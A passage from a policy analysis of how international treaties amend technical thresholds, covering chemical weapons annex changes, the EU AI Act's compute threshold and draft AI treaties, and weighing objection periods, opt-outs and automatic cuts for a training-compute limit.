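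Germany's parliament delegated part of the decision in advance. The 1994 law approving the Chemical Weapons Convention lets the government bring administrative changes into German law by regulation, with the consent of the Bundesrat, the chamber that represents the state governments. According to the Bundesrat's *Verordnung zu einer verwaltungsmäßigen Modifikation des Chemiewaffenübereinkommens* (2003), the government asked for that consent to the saxitoxin change in April 2003. The deadline for objecting had passed nearly four years earlier, so the Bundesrat could decide how the change entered German law but could no longer affect whether Germany was bound by it.

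Under a 1994 Dutch law, parliament does not have to approve a later change to an annex that only carries out the treaty's provisions, unless it reserved the right to do so when it approved the treaty. Legislators can therefore keep control of the annexes they care about without having to vote on changes to all of them.

Canada's government has sometimes informed legislators of treaty changes too late for them to have any part in the decision. It tabled the Novichok changes in the House of Commons on 10 March 2020 (openparliament.ca, 2020), eleven months after the objection period had ended, although Canada had helped to propose them. In June 2025 it tabled a change to the Rotterdam Convention's list of hazardous chemicals (openparliament.ca, 2025) that the parties had adopted in May 2023.

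### An American court and the ozone parties' decisions

Even where a state has agreed to let a treaty body make rules, its courts may refuse to enforce them. The best-known example is *NRDC v. EPA*, which a federal appeals court in Washington decided in August 2006. The Montreal Protocol banned methyl bromide in developed countries from 2005, except for critical uses that the parties approved. In 2004 they approved 8,942 tonnes for the United States, of which 7,659 could come from new production or imports. The parties had also decided that countries should allow new production only if existing stocks could not meet the need.

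The Natural Resources Defense Council, an environmental group, sued the Environmental Protection Agency for allowing new production without making users draw down their stocks first. The group relied on the parties' decisions, because the Clean Air Act let the agency grant exemptions only so far as they were consistent with the protocol.

The court dismissed the challenge. It treated the decisions as political commitments between governments, which American judges could not enforce unless Congress had made them law. Reading the statute to make the decisions enforceable would have let governments at an international meeting make American law after ratification, without action by the Senate or Congress. The judges thought this raised serious constitutional questions and doubted that Congress had intended it.

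The ruling did not decide whether courts must enforce adjustments, which Congress had covered separately. The Clean Air Act defines the Montreal Protocol as including adjustments, and it requires the agency to speed up a phase-out if the protocol's schedule becomes stricter. American companies can therefore expect regulations that implement an adjustment, whereas an ordinary decision of the parties may have no effect in court. But the constitutional doubt could extend to adjustments, since they are also rules that foreign governments help to make after ratification. A compute threshold set only by a decision of the parties would be open to the same challenge in the United States, where many of the largest models are trained.

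### Bound before national law is ready

Once an amendment binds a state, the state has to comply even if it hasn't yet updated its own law. Article 27 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties bars a state from citing its internal law to justify breaking a treaty. Most treaties give states time to update their laws, 180 days under the Chemical Weapons Convention, but states use that time very differently.

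| State and change | Treaty date | National law in place | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finland, saxitoxin | 31 October 1999 | 31 October 1999 | None |
| Germany, saxitoxin | 31 October 1999 | After 11 April 2003 | Over 41 months |
| Australia, Novichoks | 7 June 2020 | 7 June 2020 | None |
| United States, Novichoks (industry rules) | 7 June 2020 | 7 January 2021 | 7 months |
| Canada, Novichoks (import list) | 7 June 2020 | 24 June 2022 | Over 24 months |

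Finland was the first party to tell the OPCW that it had changed its law to allow quicker transfers of saxitoxin, the shellfish poison. The OPCW noted that several others were still working on theirs in January 2000. Germany's regulation came more than three years after that. The accompanying memorandum states that no party had objected, which confirms that the parties approved the change by silence. It also explains why New Zealand gives a later date for the change, 9 March 2000, which is when an editorial correction took effect.

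Germany's delay did little harm. The change relaxed a duty to give notice, so a country that kept to the old thirty-day notice period broke no rule, and the German government said Germans hardly ever imported or exported the toxin. Delay can do more harm when a change adds a duty, because a government may have no power to make companies comply until it has a law.

The Novichok changes added duties. Australia's chemical weapons and customs regulations both took effect on the date the changes entered into force under the treaty, according to the Australian foreign ministry's *Amendment of the Chemical Weapons (Prohibition) Regulations 1997*. Officials had checked with industry and found that nobody in the country was making or using the chemicals. The American rule, *Chemical Weapons Convention Regulations* (2021), took effect seven months late.

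Canada's record is less clear because sources disagree on when the changes came into force. Canada Treaty Series' *Amendments to the Convention on the Prohibition of the Development, Production, Stockpiling* (2023) gives 5 February 2021 as the date for Canada, but a change approved under the convention takes effect for every party at once. Rob Oliphant, speaking for the government in December 2023, gave 7 June 2020 in the debate on openparliament.ca's *An Act to amend the Chemical Weapons Convention Implementation Act*.

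The February date most likely marks the end of Canada's own approval process. The House of Commons suspended its normal sittings because of the pandemic three days after the government first tabled the changes. The government tabled a chemical weapons amendment, presumably containing the same changes, on 30 September 2020 (openparliament.ca, 2020). Canadian policy is to wait 21 sitting days after tabling before taking any step that binds the country, and formal approval early the next year would fit that sequence. This is an inference, because the Treaty Series does not include an explanation. If it is correct, officials completed an approval that the convention did not require, for changes that had already bound Canada for almost eight months.

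Canadian law had kept up on the most important point. The country's main statute, Department of Justice Canada's *Chemical Weapons Convention Implementation Act* (1995), defines the convention "as amended from time to time" and bans making or possessing anything on the convention's Schedule 1 without a licence. The ban therefore extended to the new chemicals on 7 June 2020, without a vote in Parliament. Offenders could face up to five years in prison.

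The statute also contained a copy of the old list, without the new chemicals. In March 2020 the Government of Canada (2020) warned that this copy would "soon be out of date" and introduced a bill to remove it. That bill died, and a second one passed the Senate but stalled in the House of Commons in 2021, according to the Parliament of Canada's *An Act to amend the Chemical Weapons Convention Implementation Act* (2020). A third became law on 20 June 2024 (Department of Justice Canada, 2024). The convention's text prevailed throughout, but anyone who checked only the statute would have thought the new chemicals were not on the list.

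The rules for trade also lagged. Canada added the chemicals to its export controls in 2021 and to its import list in June 2022. The import change took two years even though it needed only a cabinet order. According to Canada Gazette's *Order Amending the Import Control List* (2022), it was exempt from advance publication and expected to cost nothing, because the only two bodies in the country licensed to hold such chemicals were part of the government. Mondaq's *Canada adopts new export controls and amends process for introducing future controls* reports that Canada also changed its export procedure to shorten such delays.

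Canada and the United States had both sponsored the joint proposal, so their lateness cannot be a sign of opposition. Both also had enough lawyers. When a treaty relies on national law, delays like these are likely even from states that want the change.

Laws that refer to a treaty as amended from time to time solve much of this problem. Since 2015 British ministers have been able to write shipping regulations this way, so an amendment can become enforceable in Britain on the day it takes effect under the treaty. But parliament then loses its last chance to consider the change. If ministers did not tell parliament about the amendment during the objection period, a new criminal offence can come into force without legislators having heard of it.

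### When earlier consent is enough

The legal argument for advance consent holds if the amendment falls within the clause the state ratified and the treaty body followed the procedure. For that consent to justify the amendment as well as make it lawful, the ratifying parliament should have been able to foresee what kind of rule might follow. A clause that let the parties raise or lower a compute threshold for safety testing would meet this standard, since legislators could work out what a tenfold change would mean. If the parties later used the same clause to turn the testing threshold into a ban on training, nobody would have knowingly consented to that change.

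The consent is also weaker if a state had no real opportunity to refuse. To have one, a government needs the text, an explanation of its effects, and enough time and staff to study both. Small administrations could share this work through a regional office or get an independent assessment from the treaty's secretariat. If a state cannot opt out, its opportunity comes earlier, during the negotiations and the vote, so a state that could not afford to attend has a reasonable complaint.

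Parliament should hear of an amendment before the objection period ends, as the American condition on chemicals requires. A short notice to a committee would usually be enough, with a vote only on changes that legislators singled out when they approved the treaty, as Dutch law allows.

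## How existing AI thresholds can be changed

Under the EU's AI Act, the European Parliament can block a change to an AI compute threshold before it takes effect, but few national parliaments can similarly block a change to a shipping or chemical weapons treaty. No treaty in force is known to contain a compute threshold, so outside the AI Act, procedures for changing one exist only in researchers' drafts.

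### Europe's delegated acts

The AI Act presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities from 10²⁵ FLOP upward. The European Commission's *Article 51* makes the Commission, the EU's executive, responsible for amending that threshold when technical progress requires it. The Commission does this through a delegated act, a rule it makes under powers given to it by the EU's legislators.

The Commission must first consult experts chosen by the member states. It then adopts the delegated act and sends it to the European Parliament and to the Council of the EU, where national ministers sit. They can reject the act but cannot amend it. Under Article 97(6), as reproduced in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Chapter XI*, the act enters into force only if neither objects within three months, a period that either can extend by three more. To object, Parliament needs a majority of all its members, which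 is 361 of 720. The Council needs a qualified majority, which is well over half the governments, representing at least 65 per cent of the EU's population.

This is close to tacit acceptance, since three months of silence would bind 27 countries to a new threshold. The main difference is that a single government cannot opt out by objecting. A third of the governments also cannot block the change, although they could under SOLAS.

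The Commission's power also renews tacitly. According to activeMind.legal's *Article 97*, it lasts for five years from 1 August 2024 and then continues for another five unless Parliament or the Council opposes this at least three months before the end. Either can also revoke the power at any time, but acts already in force would remain so, according to Mishcon de Reya's *Article 97*. SOLAS has no equivalent way to revoke its tacit procedure, which its parties can change only by explicit acceptance.

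The procedure is easier to run inside the EU because member states gave up much more sovereignty when they joined than parties to an ordinary treaty do. A delegated act that amends an EU regulation applies directly in every member state, so the 27 national parliaments don't have to update their laws, whereas the parties to the Chemical Weapons Convention had to update theirs to cover the Novichok agents. The EU's court can settle disputes about whether the Commission has exceeded its power, and voters elect one of the two bodies that can object to the act. A treaty between the United States and China would have none of these features, and its negotiators could copy the three-month objection period much more easily than the institutions that make it acceptable.

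The Commission is not known to have used its power to change the threshold. In *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*, Bertuzzi (2026) reported in April that the Commission had not committed to an update, although experts and EU governments had urged one. The figure dates from 2023, and tens of models were expected to pass it within months. The *Digital Omnibus on AI* (Council of the EU, 2026) amended the AI Act in July 2026, but Article 97 still lists the power to change the threshold. The objection period has never started, so it is not the obstacle. Under the Act, the Commission must amend the figure "when necessary", but it has no deadline for deciding whether an amendment is necessary.

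An outdated figure does less harm in the AI Act than it would in a ban, because the figure only creates a presumption. The Commission can designate a model below 10²⁵ FLOP if its capabilities or impact are equivalent, either on its own initiative or after an alert from a scientific panel. A provider can also contest the presumption for a model above the threshold. But each case takes time and evidence, and if dozens of models pass the threshold, the Commission may have to spend much of its time on models no longer near the frontier.

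### A convention with no number in it

The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation of 46 states that is separate from the EU, opened a Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence for signature in September 2024. The convention sets general duties to protect human rights, democracy and the rule of law when governments and companies use AI, but it has no compute threshold.

The Council of Europe (2026) counted 21 signatories to its AI convention when Albania signed on 15 June 2026. The convention enters into force at least three months after five signatories have ratified it, including at least three Council of Europe members. The EU ratified it on 15 May 2026, which counts towards the five ratifications but not the three required from members. In late June, the Dutch Treaty Database's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* still gave no date of entry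 into force for the EU, and there is no sign that the convention has entered into force since.

Its amendment clause, Article 28, would be poorly suited to updating a compute threshold. The organisation's Committee of Ministers must approve an amendment after hearing the opinion of the parties' conference. Every party must then accept it, and it takes effect thirty days after the last acceptance. This is stricter than the two-thirds rule that stopped every amendment to the 1960 shipping convention. Canada and Japan, which have signed but are not members of the organisation, would have no vote in the Committee of Ministers, but either could hold up an amendment indefinitely by doing nothing.

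### Who could change the number in the draft treaties

Researchers disagree by a factor of a thousand about where a ban on AI training should start. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight proposals. One would prohibit training above 10²⁴ FLOP, another above 10²⁵, and two above 10²⁷, with licences required from 10²⁵. The other four deal mainly with verification and do not specify a threshold.

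The lowest figure comes from Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American non-profit whose leaders expect that superintelligence built with today's methods would kill everyone. Their draft also prohibits using more than 10²³ FLOP to train existing models further, and requires any training above 10²² FLOP to be monitored. MIRI's *Summary* (May 2026) keeps all three numbers.

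In *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, Finke (2026) starts from a similar cap but asks how the parties could raise it once AI development was safe enough.

| | EU AI Act | Scher and colleagues | Finke |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main threshold | 10²⁵ FLOP, for extra duties | 10²⁴ FLOP, for a ban | A cap, with no figure given |
| Who proposes a change | The Commission | A technical body | A new organisation |
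| Support needed | None, unless Parliament or the Council objects | No veto from the Executive Council | All parties, or a chosen group of them |
| Speed | Three to six months after adoption | Immediate in an emergency, otherwise no set time | Conditions agreed within five years |
| Effect of one state's objection | None | A veto for Council members, nothing for others | Can prevent agreement |

In the MIRI draft, the Executive Council at first consists of only the United States and China, and each has a veto. The head of the technical body can change a threshold at once if waiting would be a security risk, but the change lapses after thirty days unless the Council approves it. For ordinary changes, the draft seems to reverse this default, letting the technical body's decision stand unless a Council member vetoes it. The draft gives no deadline for the veto. A real treaty would need one so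 that developers could tell when a new limit had become final.

Scher and colleagues argue that requiring consensus protects the limits against short-term pressure to relax them. It does, but it also lets either government block a lower limit. As algorithms improve, a fixed limit permits more capable models every year, so a deadlock favours whichever government wants looser rules. The emergency power relieves this problem for only a month.

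The nuclear safeguards lists have not changed since 1997 because nobody has to review them. The draft does deal well with this problem. The technical body can test models trained within the limits to find out whether the thresholds need revising, and the Council must hold a review conference every three years.

Other parties have very little say. They can recommend amendments, which the Council may ignore, and the Council can amend even the articles without anyone else's ratification. A state that objects can leave on twelve months' notice, but it must first give up or disable its larger clusters of AI chips. *Article III* of a related draft, on the website of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book by two of MIRI's leaders, gives smaller states more say. A conference of all the parties revises that draft's annexes, although only on the Executive Council's recommendation.

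Finke's proposal reverses the usual effect of silence, because the cap on AI would last only if governments acted to keep it. A new organisation would have five years to propose the conditions for raising the cap, and the parties would have to agree to them. If they could not agree, they could extend the agreement for two years or end it. Finke takes the idea of settling details later from the 1985 Vienna Convention on the ozone layer, which committed states to research before they had agreed on any cuts. Unlike the convention, Finke's proposal would apply restrictions from the start. Finke acknowledges that, with a fixed end date, developers who expected the cap to expire could spend the five years preparing to expand.

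*New AI safety treaty paper out* proposes a compute threshold that would trigger audits by a network of national AI safety institutes, which could pause development if the risks were unacceptable. An outdated threshold would matter less under this system.

Several researchers borrow from older treaties, but they seldom borrow the amendment procedures. *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023) draws on the Chemical Weapons Convention and the nuclear non-proliferation treaty. Scher and colleagues take their challenge inspections from the Chemical Weapons Convention and, unusually, also discuss its amendment clause. They note that the convention has an easier route for administrative and technical changes and say that similar language "could be added" to their draft. They do not address the rule that a single objection forces a vote, which would fit poorly with a two-member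 council in which each side has a veto.

The best-known proposal modelled on aviation and shipping is *International Governance of Civilian AI* (2023), by Trager, Harack and colleagues. Under it, an international body would certify each country's oversight of AI, and states would refuse imports that relied on AI from uncertified countries. The main feature it takes from ICAO and IMO is the auditing of governments, backed by the threat of lost market access. No published AI draft is known to copy the SOLAS objection period or aviation's notice of differences.

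### Why a fixed figure goes out of date

Better algorithms are the best-measured reason for changing a threshold. Scher and colleagues use a 2024 estimate that the computation needed to reach a given capability falls to a third each year, faster than the yearly halving assumed for the treaties above. Partly to leave a margin for such progress, they set their limit slightly below the 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP used to train DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model released in December 2024. At the estimated rate, a developer could match DeepSeek-V3 without breaking the limit after about a year.

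Two studies from 2025 suggest treating that rate with caution. Ho, Denain and colleagues, in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, used test scores and got estimates higher than earlier ones but broadly consistent with them. Gundlach and colleagues, in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, found that most of the gains since 2012 came from changes that help more as models get larger, and that small models had improved much more slowly. If the second study is right, a monitoring threshold of 10²² FLOP would go out of date more slowly than a ban at 10²⁵, so the parties should not assume one rate fits both.

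Progress is also uneven. According to the 2024 estimate, the transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the computation needed about sevenfold, equal to nearly two years of average progress. A regular review could easily come too late for the next such invention.

A training threshold also doesn't count the computation that developers use after training. Since OpenAI released its o1 model in 2024, developers have built models that reason at length before answering, which do better on hard problems when given more computation. Two models trained with the same amount of computation can therefore have quite different abilities. Scher and colleagues see this as an early sign that their approach may become less effective, but say that controlling how people use models would require more invasive measures than controlling training.

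Distillation, in which a developer trains a smaller model on a larger one's answers, creates a similar gap. In January 2025 DeepSeek published a 32-billion-parameter model that it had trained on about 800,000 examples, most of them generated by its much larger R1 model. The smaller model beat OpenAI's o1-mini on several tests. If the examples averaged 5,000 tokens and DeepSeek trained on them twice, the extra training took about 1.5 × 10²¹ FLOP, too little even to require monitoring under the MIRI draft. The model DeepSeek started from had taken far more computation to train, but anyone could already download it. Drafters could also count the computation used to produce the examples, but inspectors would then have to find out where a developer's data came from.

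The parties can lower the threshold in response, but only as far as inspectors can enforce it. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that satellites can mostly detect data centres with the equivalent of 10,000 H100s, a widely used Nvidia AI chip, if nobody is trying to hide them. A site with 1,000 has cooling equipment much like a hospital's. On the MIRI draft's assumptions about chip performance, 1,000 H100s would reach 10²⁴ FLOP in about twelve days. If the compute needed for a given capability fell threefold each year, the parties would have to lower the limit ninefold after two years to cover the same capabilities. A little over 100 chips, roughly what fits in a shipping container, could then exceed the new limit in twelve days.

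The MIRI draft would ban research into better training methods to slow the decline itself. If the ban worked, the parties would need to revise the threshold less often. But it would also be the most intrusive part of the agreement, because governments would interview researchers and monitor where they work. Koopmanschap and Barten leave it to future work to measure how much a research ban could achieve.

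### Whether computation is the right thing to limit

Sara Hooker argues in *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024) that the relationship between computation and risk is highly uncertain and changes quickly, and that thresholds as governments now use them will probably fail to reduce risk. On this view, a faster amendment procedure would not solve the problem, because computation would still be a poor measure of risk.

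Finke describes the obvious alternative of restricting models by what they can do, such as copying themselves without help or carrying out serious cyberattacks. Such a limit would not need revising each time algorithms improved. But nobody has yet defined these capabilities in a way that developers could not get around, and governments might disagree about which ones are too valuable to restrict.

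Scher and colleagues would also prefer to limit capabilities, but they chose to limit computation because nobody can reliably predict what a model will be able to do before training it. This is a good reason where training is itself the danger, since a test afterwards would come too late. It is less convincing for rules about selling or releasing a model, because the developer can test it first. Hooker's criticism therefore applies most strongly to a threshold used on its own to judge whether a model is safe, and less to one used to choose which models to examine.

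Limits on capability would need an amendment procedure too. The parties would have to agree on the tests and the passing scores, then replace the tests as developers learned to train for them. A government can check a proposed FLOP limit against its companies' plans within days, but it would need much longer to judge whether a new test measured the intended capability.

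## Designing an amendment clause for a compute threshold

Suppose 100 states, including the United States and China, have joined a treaty that forbids training an AI model with more than 10²⁶ FLOP without a licence. A year later, the treaty's technical body finds that developers can reach the same capabilities with a third of the computation, and it proposes lowering the threshold to about 3.3 × 10²⁵ FLOP. The amendment clause determines how soon the new threshold applies and to which states.

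### One proposal under five clauses

Each row of the table uses the rules of existing treaties. The times run from adoption (for chemical weapons, from the Executive Council's recommendation), assuming notices go out at once. The numbers of objections are for a vote in which all 100 parties take part.

| Form | Shortest time to effect | Objections that block | Position of a state that objects and loses |
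|---|---|---|---|
| Blocking minority (shipping) | 16 months under MARPOL, 18 under SOLAS | 34 states, or fewer with half of world tonnage | Keeps 10²⁶, but under SOLAS others may stop accepting its certificates |
| Notice of a difference (aviation) | 3 months in law, about 8 in practice | 51 states | Keeps 10²⁶ for as long as it likes |
| One objection forces a vote (chemical weapons) | 9 months if nobody objects; 17 for the Novichoks | 1 to force the vote, then 34 votes against | Must apply the new figure |
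| Individual opt-out (health) | 12 months | None | Keeps 10²⁶ |
| No opt-out (ozone) | 6 months | None after adoption; 34 votes against, or half of either group, at the meeting | Must apply the new figure |

Amendment clauses differ in speed mostly because drafters chose different periods, not because the clauses take different forms. A blocking-minority clause could have a three-month objection period, and a clause without opt-outs could make everyone wait a year. But short periods can lead to rejections. Several governments rejected the 2024 health amendments only because they could not finish their domestic procedures within ten months.

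A state that keeps the old figure is still subject to the treaty. Its developers still need a licence above 10²⁶ FLOP, and the only difference is that they can also train without one between 3.3 × 10²⁵ and 10²⁶. That gap grows if the state refuses every cut. After three yearly cuts, each to a third of the previous figure, the other states' threshold would be 3.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP, and the objector's would be 27 times higher.

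### How far the threshold drifts

If the computation needed for a given capability falls by a factor of r each year, the equivalent of a 10²⁶ FLOP threshold after t years is 10²⁶ divided by rᵗ. With r = 3, after sixteen months (1.33 years), rᵗ is 4.3 and the equivalent threshold is 2.3 × 10²⁵ FLOP. The table gives the results in units of 10²⁵ FLOP. The last two columns add a year before adoption for the technical body to notice the change, gather evidence and circulate a proposal.

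| Time from adoption to effect | r = 3 | r = 6 | r = 3, with a year before | r = 6, with a year before |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 months (nuclear safeguards lists) | 6.9 | 5.5 | 2.3 | 0.92 |
| 6 months (ozone) | 5.8 | 4.1 | 1.9 | 0.68 |
| 12 months (health) | 3.3 | 1.7 | 1.1 | 0.28 |
| 16 months (MARPOL) | 2.3 | 0.92 | 0.77 | 0.15 |
| 19 months (the SOLAS security rules of 2002) | 1.8 | 0.59 | 0.59 | 0.10 |

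A year spent preparing an amendment does as much harm as a year spent waiting for objections. If preparation took two years, as it usually does at ICAO, each figure in the middle columns would have to be divided by 9 or 36. A fixed review date helps reduce this delay. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) describes a draft treaty by Miotti and Wasil in which the parties would meet at least once a year in Geneva to review the threshold.

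The technical body can also propose a threshold suited to the date the amendment takes effect. If r stayed at 3, a proposal of 3.3 × 10²⁵ that was right on the day of the vote would be 4.3 times too high when it took effect on MARPOL's timetable. A body that expected this could propose 7.7 × 10²⁴ instead. If r turned out to be 6, that lower figure would still be 2.5 times too high, compared with 11 times for 3.3 × 10²⁵.

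But nobody knows r well enough to write it into a treaty. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) reports a 2024 estimate by Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, based on 231 language models, that the computation needed for a fixed performance had halved every 8.4 months, which makes r about 2.7. Their 95 per cent confidence interval of 4.5 to 14.3 months puts r between 1.8 and 6.3, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives a similar range of 2 to 6. The table's upper value of 6 is a newer estimate, which *From AGI to ASI* (2026) credits to a 2025 paper by Ho and others.

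Some estimates are far higher. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* tracks the least training computation any model has needed so far to reach each capability level. The result depends on subjective weights for the different levels, so it is a weak basis for a legal limit. But if r were 60, none of the procedures in the table could keep the threshold up to date, since even a four-month procedure would leave it nearly four times too high, and a 16-month one would leave it about 235 times too high.

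The treaty could also change r. If, as Gundlach and colleagues found, most past progress came from changes that help more as training runs get larger, a limit on large runs might slow further progress. Automation could speed it up. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) points out that algorithmic progress comes mostly from ordinary research and engineering, which AI systems may take over fairly early. The technical body should therefore measure r again at each review rather than rely on the negotiators' estimate.

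### Blocking by share of computing power

In shipping, states with half of the world's tonnage can block an amendment. The equivalent for AI would be states with half of the world's AI computing power. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI chips, has published several estimates of each country's share.

| Measure | United States | China |
|---|---|---|
| Where AI computing power has ended up since 2022 | 72% | About 10% |
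| Ownership at the end of 2025 | Over 70% (five companies) | Just over 5% |
| Performance of chip clusters, May 2025 | About 75% | 15% |

The first row comes from Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, the second from Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) and the third from an older Epoch AI estimate. Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast* puts China's share at about 11 per cent, measured by electrical power.

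On all three measures in the table, the United States could block an amendment alone. China could not, and neither could every other state acting together, because they have only about 28 per cent between them. A test that looked neutral in the treaty text would therefore give only the United States a veto. To give China one too, drafters would have to lower the blocking share to between 5 and 15 per cent, and whether China then had a veto would depend on the measure they chose.

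Shipping's test is less lopsided because no single registry comes close to half. The largest registries still matter a great deal, and their governments can change sides. Liberia and Panama backed the Net-Zero Framework in 2025 and later joined calls for major revisions, according to ENGINE's *The Week in Alt Fuels* (2026).

Drafters could cap each state's weight at, say, 25 points. If the other shares stayed as in the table's first row, the United States would have 25 points, China 10 and everyone else 18. Blocking would take 26.5 of the 53 points, so the United States would need at least one ally with a small share. The rest of the world could block without it only by acting almost unanimously. This test is fairer, but the United States would give up the veto it would have without the cap.

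Any such test also needs a rule for whose computing power counts. American companies own data centres abroad, and Chinese companies rent computing power outside China. Epoch AI's ownership figures leave out this rented computing power and smuggled chips. Epoch AI's median estimate is that smugglers had brought the equivalent of 660,000 H100s into China by the end of 2025. Adding these chips would raise China's share of ownership from about 5 per cent to about 8, by a rough calculation from Epoch AI's totals. The weights would also need frequent updating, since the computing power of newly sold chips doubles every nine months, according to Epoch AI's *AI chips*. The treaty could fix the weights on the day of adoption so that they don't change during an objection period.

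### Lowering, raising and limiting each step

A threshold that is too low makes some developers apply for licences they should not need, while one that is too high may let someone train a dangerous model that nobody has checked. If setting it too high is the worse mistake, the parties should be able to lower the threshold by tacit acceptance but should need a larger majority, or explicit acceptance, to raise it.

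The drawback is that governments will be slower to agree to a cut if they doubt they can ever reverse it. They may also have good reasons to reverse one. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025), which concerns chips with built-in controls, says parties could allow larger clusters without those controls if oversight worked well or certain capabilities proved less dangerous than feared. Licensing offices may also want a higher threshold, because the computation used for the largest models has been growing about fivefold a year and a fixed threshold covers more and more models. Allowing a three-quarters vote to raise the threshold without further ratification would be a reasonable compromise.

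Making every change difficult would not be neutral either, because a fixed threshold becomes looser as algorithms improve. If algorithmic efficiency triples each year (r = 3), leaving the threshold unchanged for a year has the same effect as tripling it would if algorithms did not improve.

Governments would more readily accept cuts by silence if the treaty limited their size. The clause might allow at most a threefold cut each year and require ratification for anything below 10²⁴. A parliament that approved the treaty would then know the lowest threshold the parties could set without ratification, and that they would need at least 4.2 years to reach it. With r = 6, however, the threshold would fall behind by a factor of two every year and be eight times too high after three years. A sixfold yearly limit would let the threshold keep up, but the parties could then reach 10²⁴ in about two and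 a half years.

Drafters could go further and make the cuts automatic, as the original Montreal Protocol did with its first halving of CFCs. The threshold would fall to a third of its previous level each year unless two-thirds of the parties voted to stop the cut. Nobody would have to propose a change, and a deadlock would leave the cuts in place. The schedule would certainly be inaccurate, but probably less so than a fixed threshold.

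| After three years | If r is 1.8 | If r is 6 |
|---|---|---|
| Threshold left at 10²⁶ | 5.8 times too high | 216 times too high |
| Automatic threefold yearly cuts | 4.6 times too low | 8 times too high |

An automatic schedule would do the most harm if progress slowed sharply and the parties could not agree to stop the schedule. Allowing only three or four automatic cuts before a compulsory review would limit that risk.

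### Changing the number or changing what it measures

The parties could make the treaty much stricter by changing what counts towards the 10²⁶ FLOP threshold, while keeping the number itself the same. Suppose a developer uses 8 × 10²⁵ FLOP to train a model and another 4 × 10²⁵ to improve it afterwards. The total is 1.2 × 10²⁶, so the developer needs a licence only if the treaty counts both stages. *International Agreements on AI Safety* notes that people disagree about whether to count later training and the computation used to run a model. It adds that the campaign group PauseAI also includes a model's number of parameters in its proposed threshold.

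A compute threshold also has to define an operation, because developers can save computing time by using less precise arithmetic. Under the draft by Scher and colleagues, inspectors would count either the raw number of operations or the equivalent number at 16-bit precision, whichever was higher. A developer therefore could not get under the threshold by switching to less precise operations and claiming that each counted for less.

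Changes of this kind should need a formal vote, and also ratification if they add a new stage of an AI model's life, such as its everyday use. The treaty could also require the technical body to recalculate the threshold whenever the measure changes, so that it covers the same past training runs as before. Governments that also wanted a stricter limit would have to propose it openly as a separate change.

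Some limits have to be changed together, however. Two of the eight proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compare also cap computing speed, at 10¹⁹ and 10²⁰ FLOP per second. Scher and colleagues would leave clusters of up to 16 H100s unmonitored, partly because such a cluster would need about two years to reach their proposed limit of 10²⁴ FLOP. If the parties cut that limit to a third, the same cluster could reach it in about eight months. They would then have to use the same amendment to reduce the maximum size of unmonitored clusters, or accept that the new limit was easier to break in secret.

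### Provisional effect

A long objection period gives developers time to train large models before a lower threshold applies. On MARPOL's timetable, they would have 16 months to train models between 3.3 × 10²⁵ and 10²⁶ FLOP without a licence, and some would probably train sooner than planned. The parties could prevent this by applying the new threshold provisionally from the day of adoption and dropping it if enough states objected. The United Nations drug commission can already place a substance under provisional control, and the MIRI draft allows thirty-day emergency changes.

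Provisional effect is easiest to defend when making companies wait does little harm. A company can start a delayed training run later, whereas inspectors cannot undo a finished one if someone has copied the model. But idle chips are expensive, and a company might lose months to a rule that never takes permanent effect. A government would also have to enforce a threshold that its parliament was still considering, which some constitutions would not allow.

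A weaker version might be enough, in which developers would have to report any planned run between the old and new thresholds once the amendment was adopted, and wait 60 days before starting it. Governments would then learn which runs the change affected before they decided whether to object. The treaty would also need a rule for runs already under way, such as letting developers finish any that began before the proposal was circulated.

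### Whether a leading state may opt out

The choice between allowing and forbidding opt-outs is difficult mainly because one state has so much of the world's computing power. If the United States opted out of the new figure of 3.3 × 10²⁵, the amendment would cover at most about 28 per cent of that power. This is a rough guide, because companies use much of their computing power to run existing models. China would then require licences from its developers in a range where their American competitors needed none. It would have good reason to opt out too, much as one objection could lead to others in whaling. The amendment would then cover less than a fifth of the world's computing power, and the remaining states would have little reason to keep it.

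A clause without opt-outs could fail earlier, because the same states might refuse to join. China, India and Russia have refused to let their silence count as consent to adding new chemicals under the Stockholm Convention. American judges have doubted that foreign governments can help make U.S. law after the Senate has approved a treaty. Governments that did join could still leave. Scher and colleagues note that a state can withdraw from the Chemical Weapons Convention on 90 days' notice.

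A withdrawal would be worse for the other parties than an opt-out. A state that opts out is still bound by the 10²⁶ limit and still admits inspectors, while a state that withdraws has no limit. Norway's objection helped to keep it in the whaling commission, whereas Japan gave up its objection and eventually left.

The right to opt out also weakens bargaining, because a government that can ignore the result has less reason to negotiate a threshold it could accept. The parties to the ozone treaty could not opt out and kept negotiating until they agreed, although it helped that their companies had replacement chemicals to sell.

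Scher and colleagues suggest ways to make leaving the treaty harder. The United States and China could install switches that let each shut down the other's large clusters, or use chips that stop working unless several governments keep renewing the chips' licences. These measures might keep states in the treaty, but they would hardly persuade a government to join if it already thought a binding amendment went too far.

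Trade pressure is more realistic, but it would work unevenly. Under the same draft, the parties would deny AI chips to states outside the agreement. An amendment clause could apply a milder restriction to states that opt out. This would affect China, since Epoch AI expects Huawei to produce less than 4 per cent as much AI computing power as Nvidia in 2026. Epoch AI also estimates that even if Huawei smuggled in ten times as much high-bandwidth memory (a part that AI chips need) as China could supply in 2028, its output would be only about 11 per cent of Nvidia's. But American export controls already restrict what China can buy, so an offer of more chips might influence it more than a threat to cut them off.

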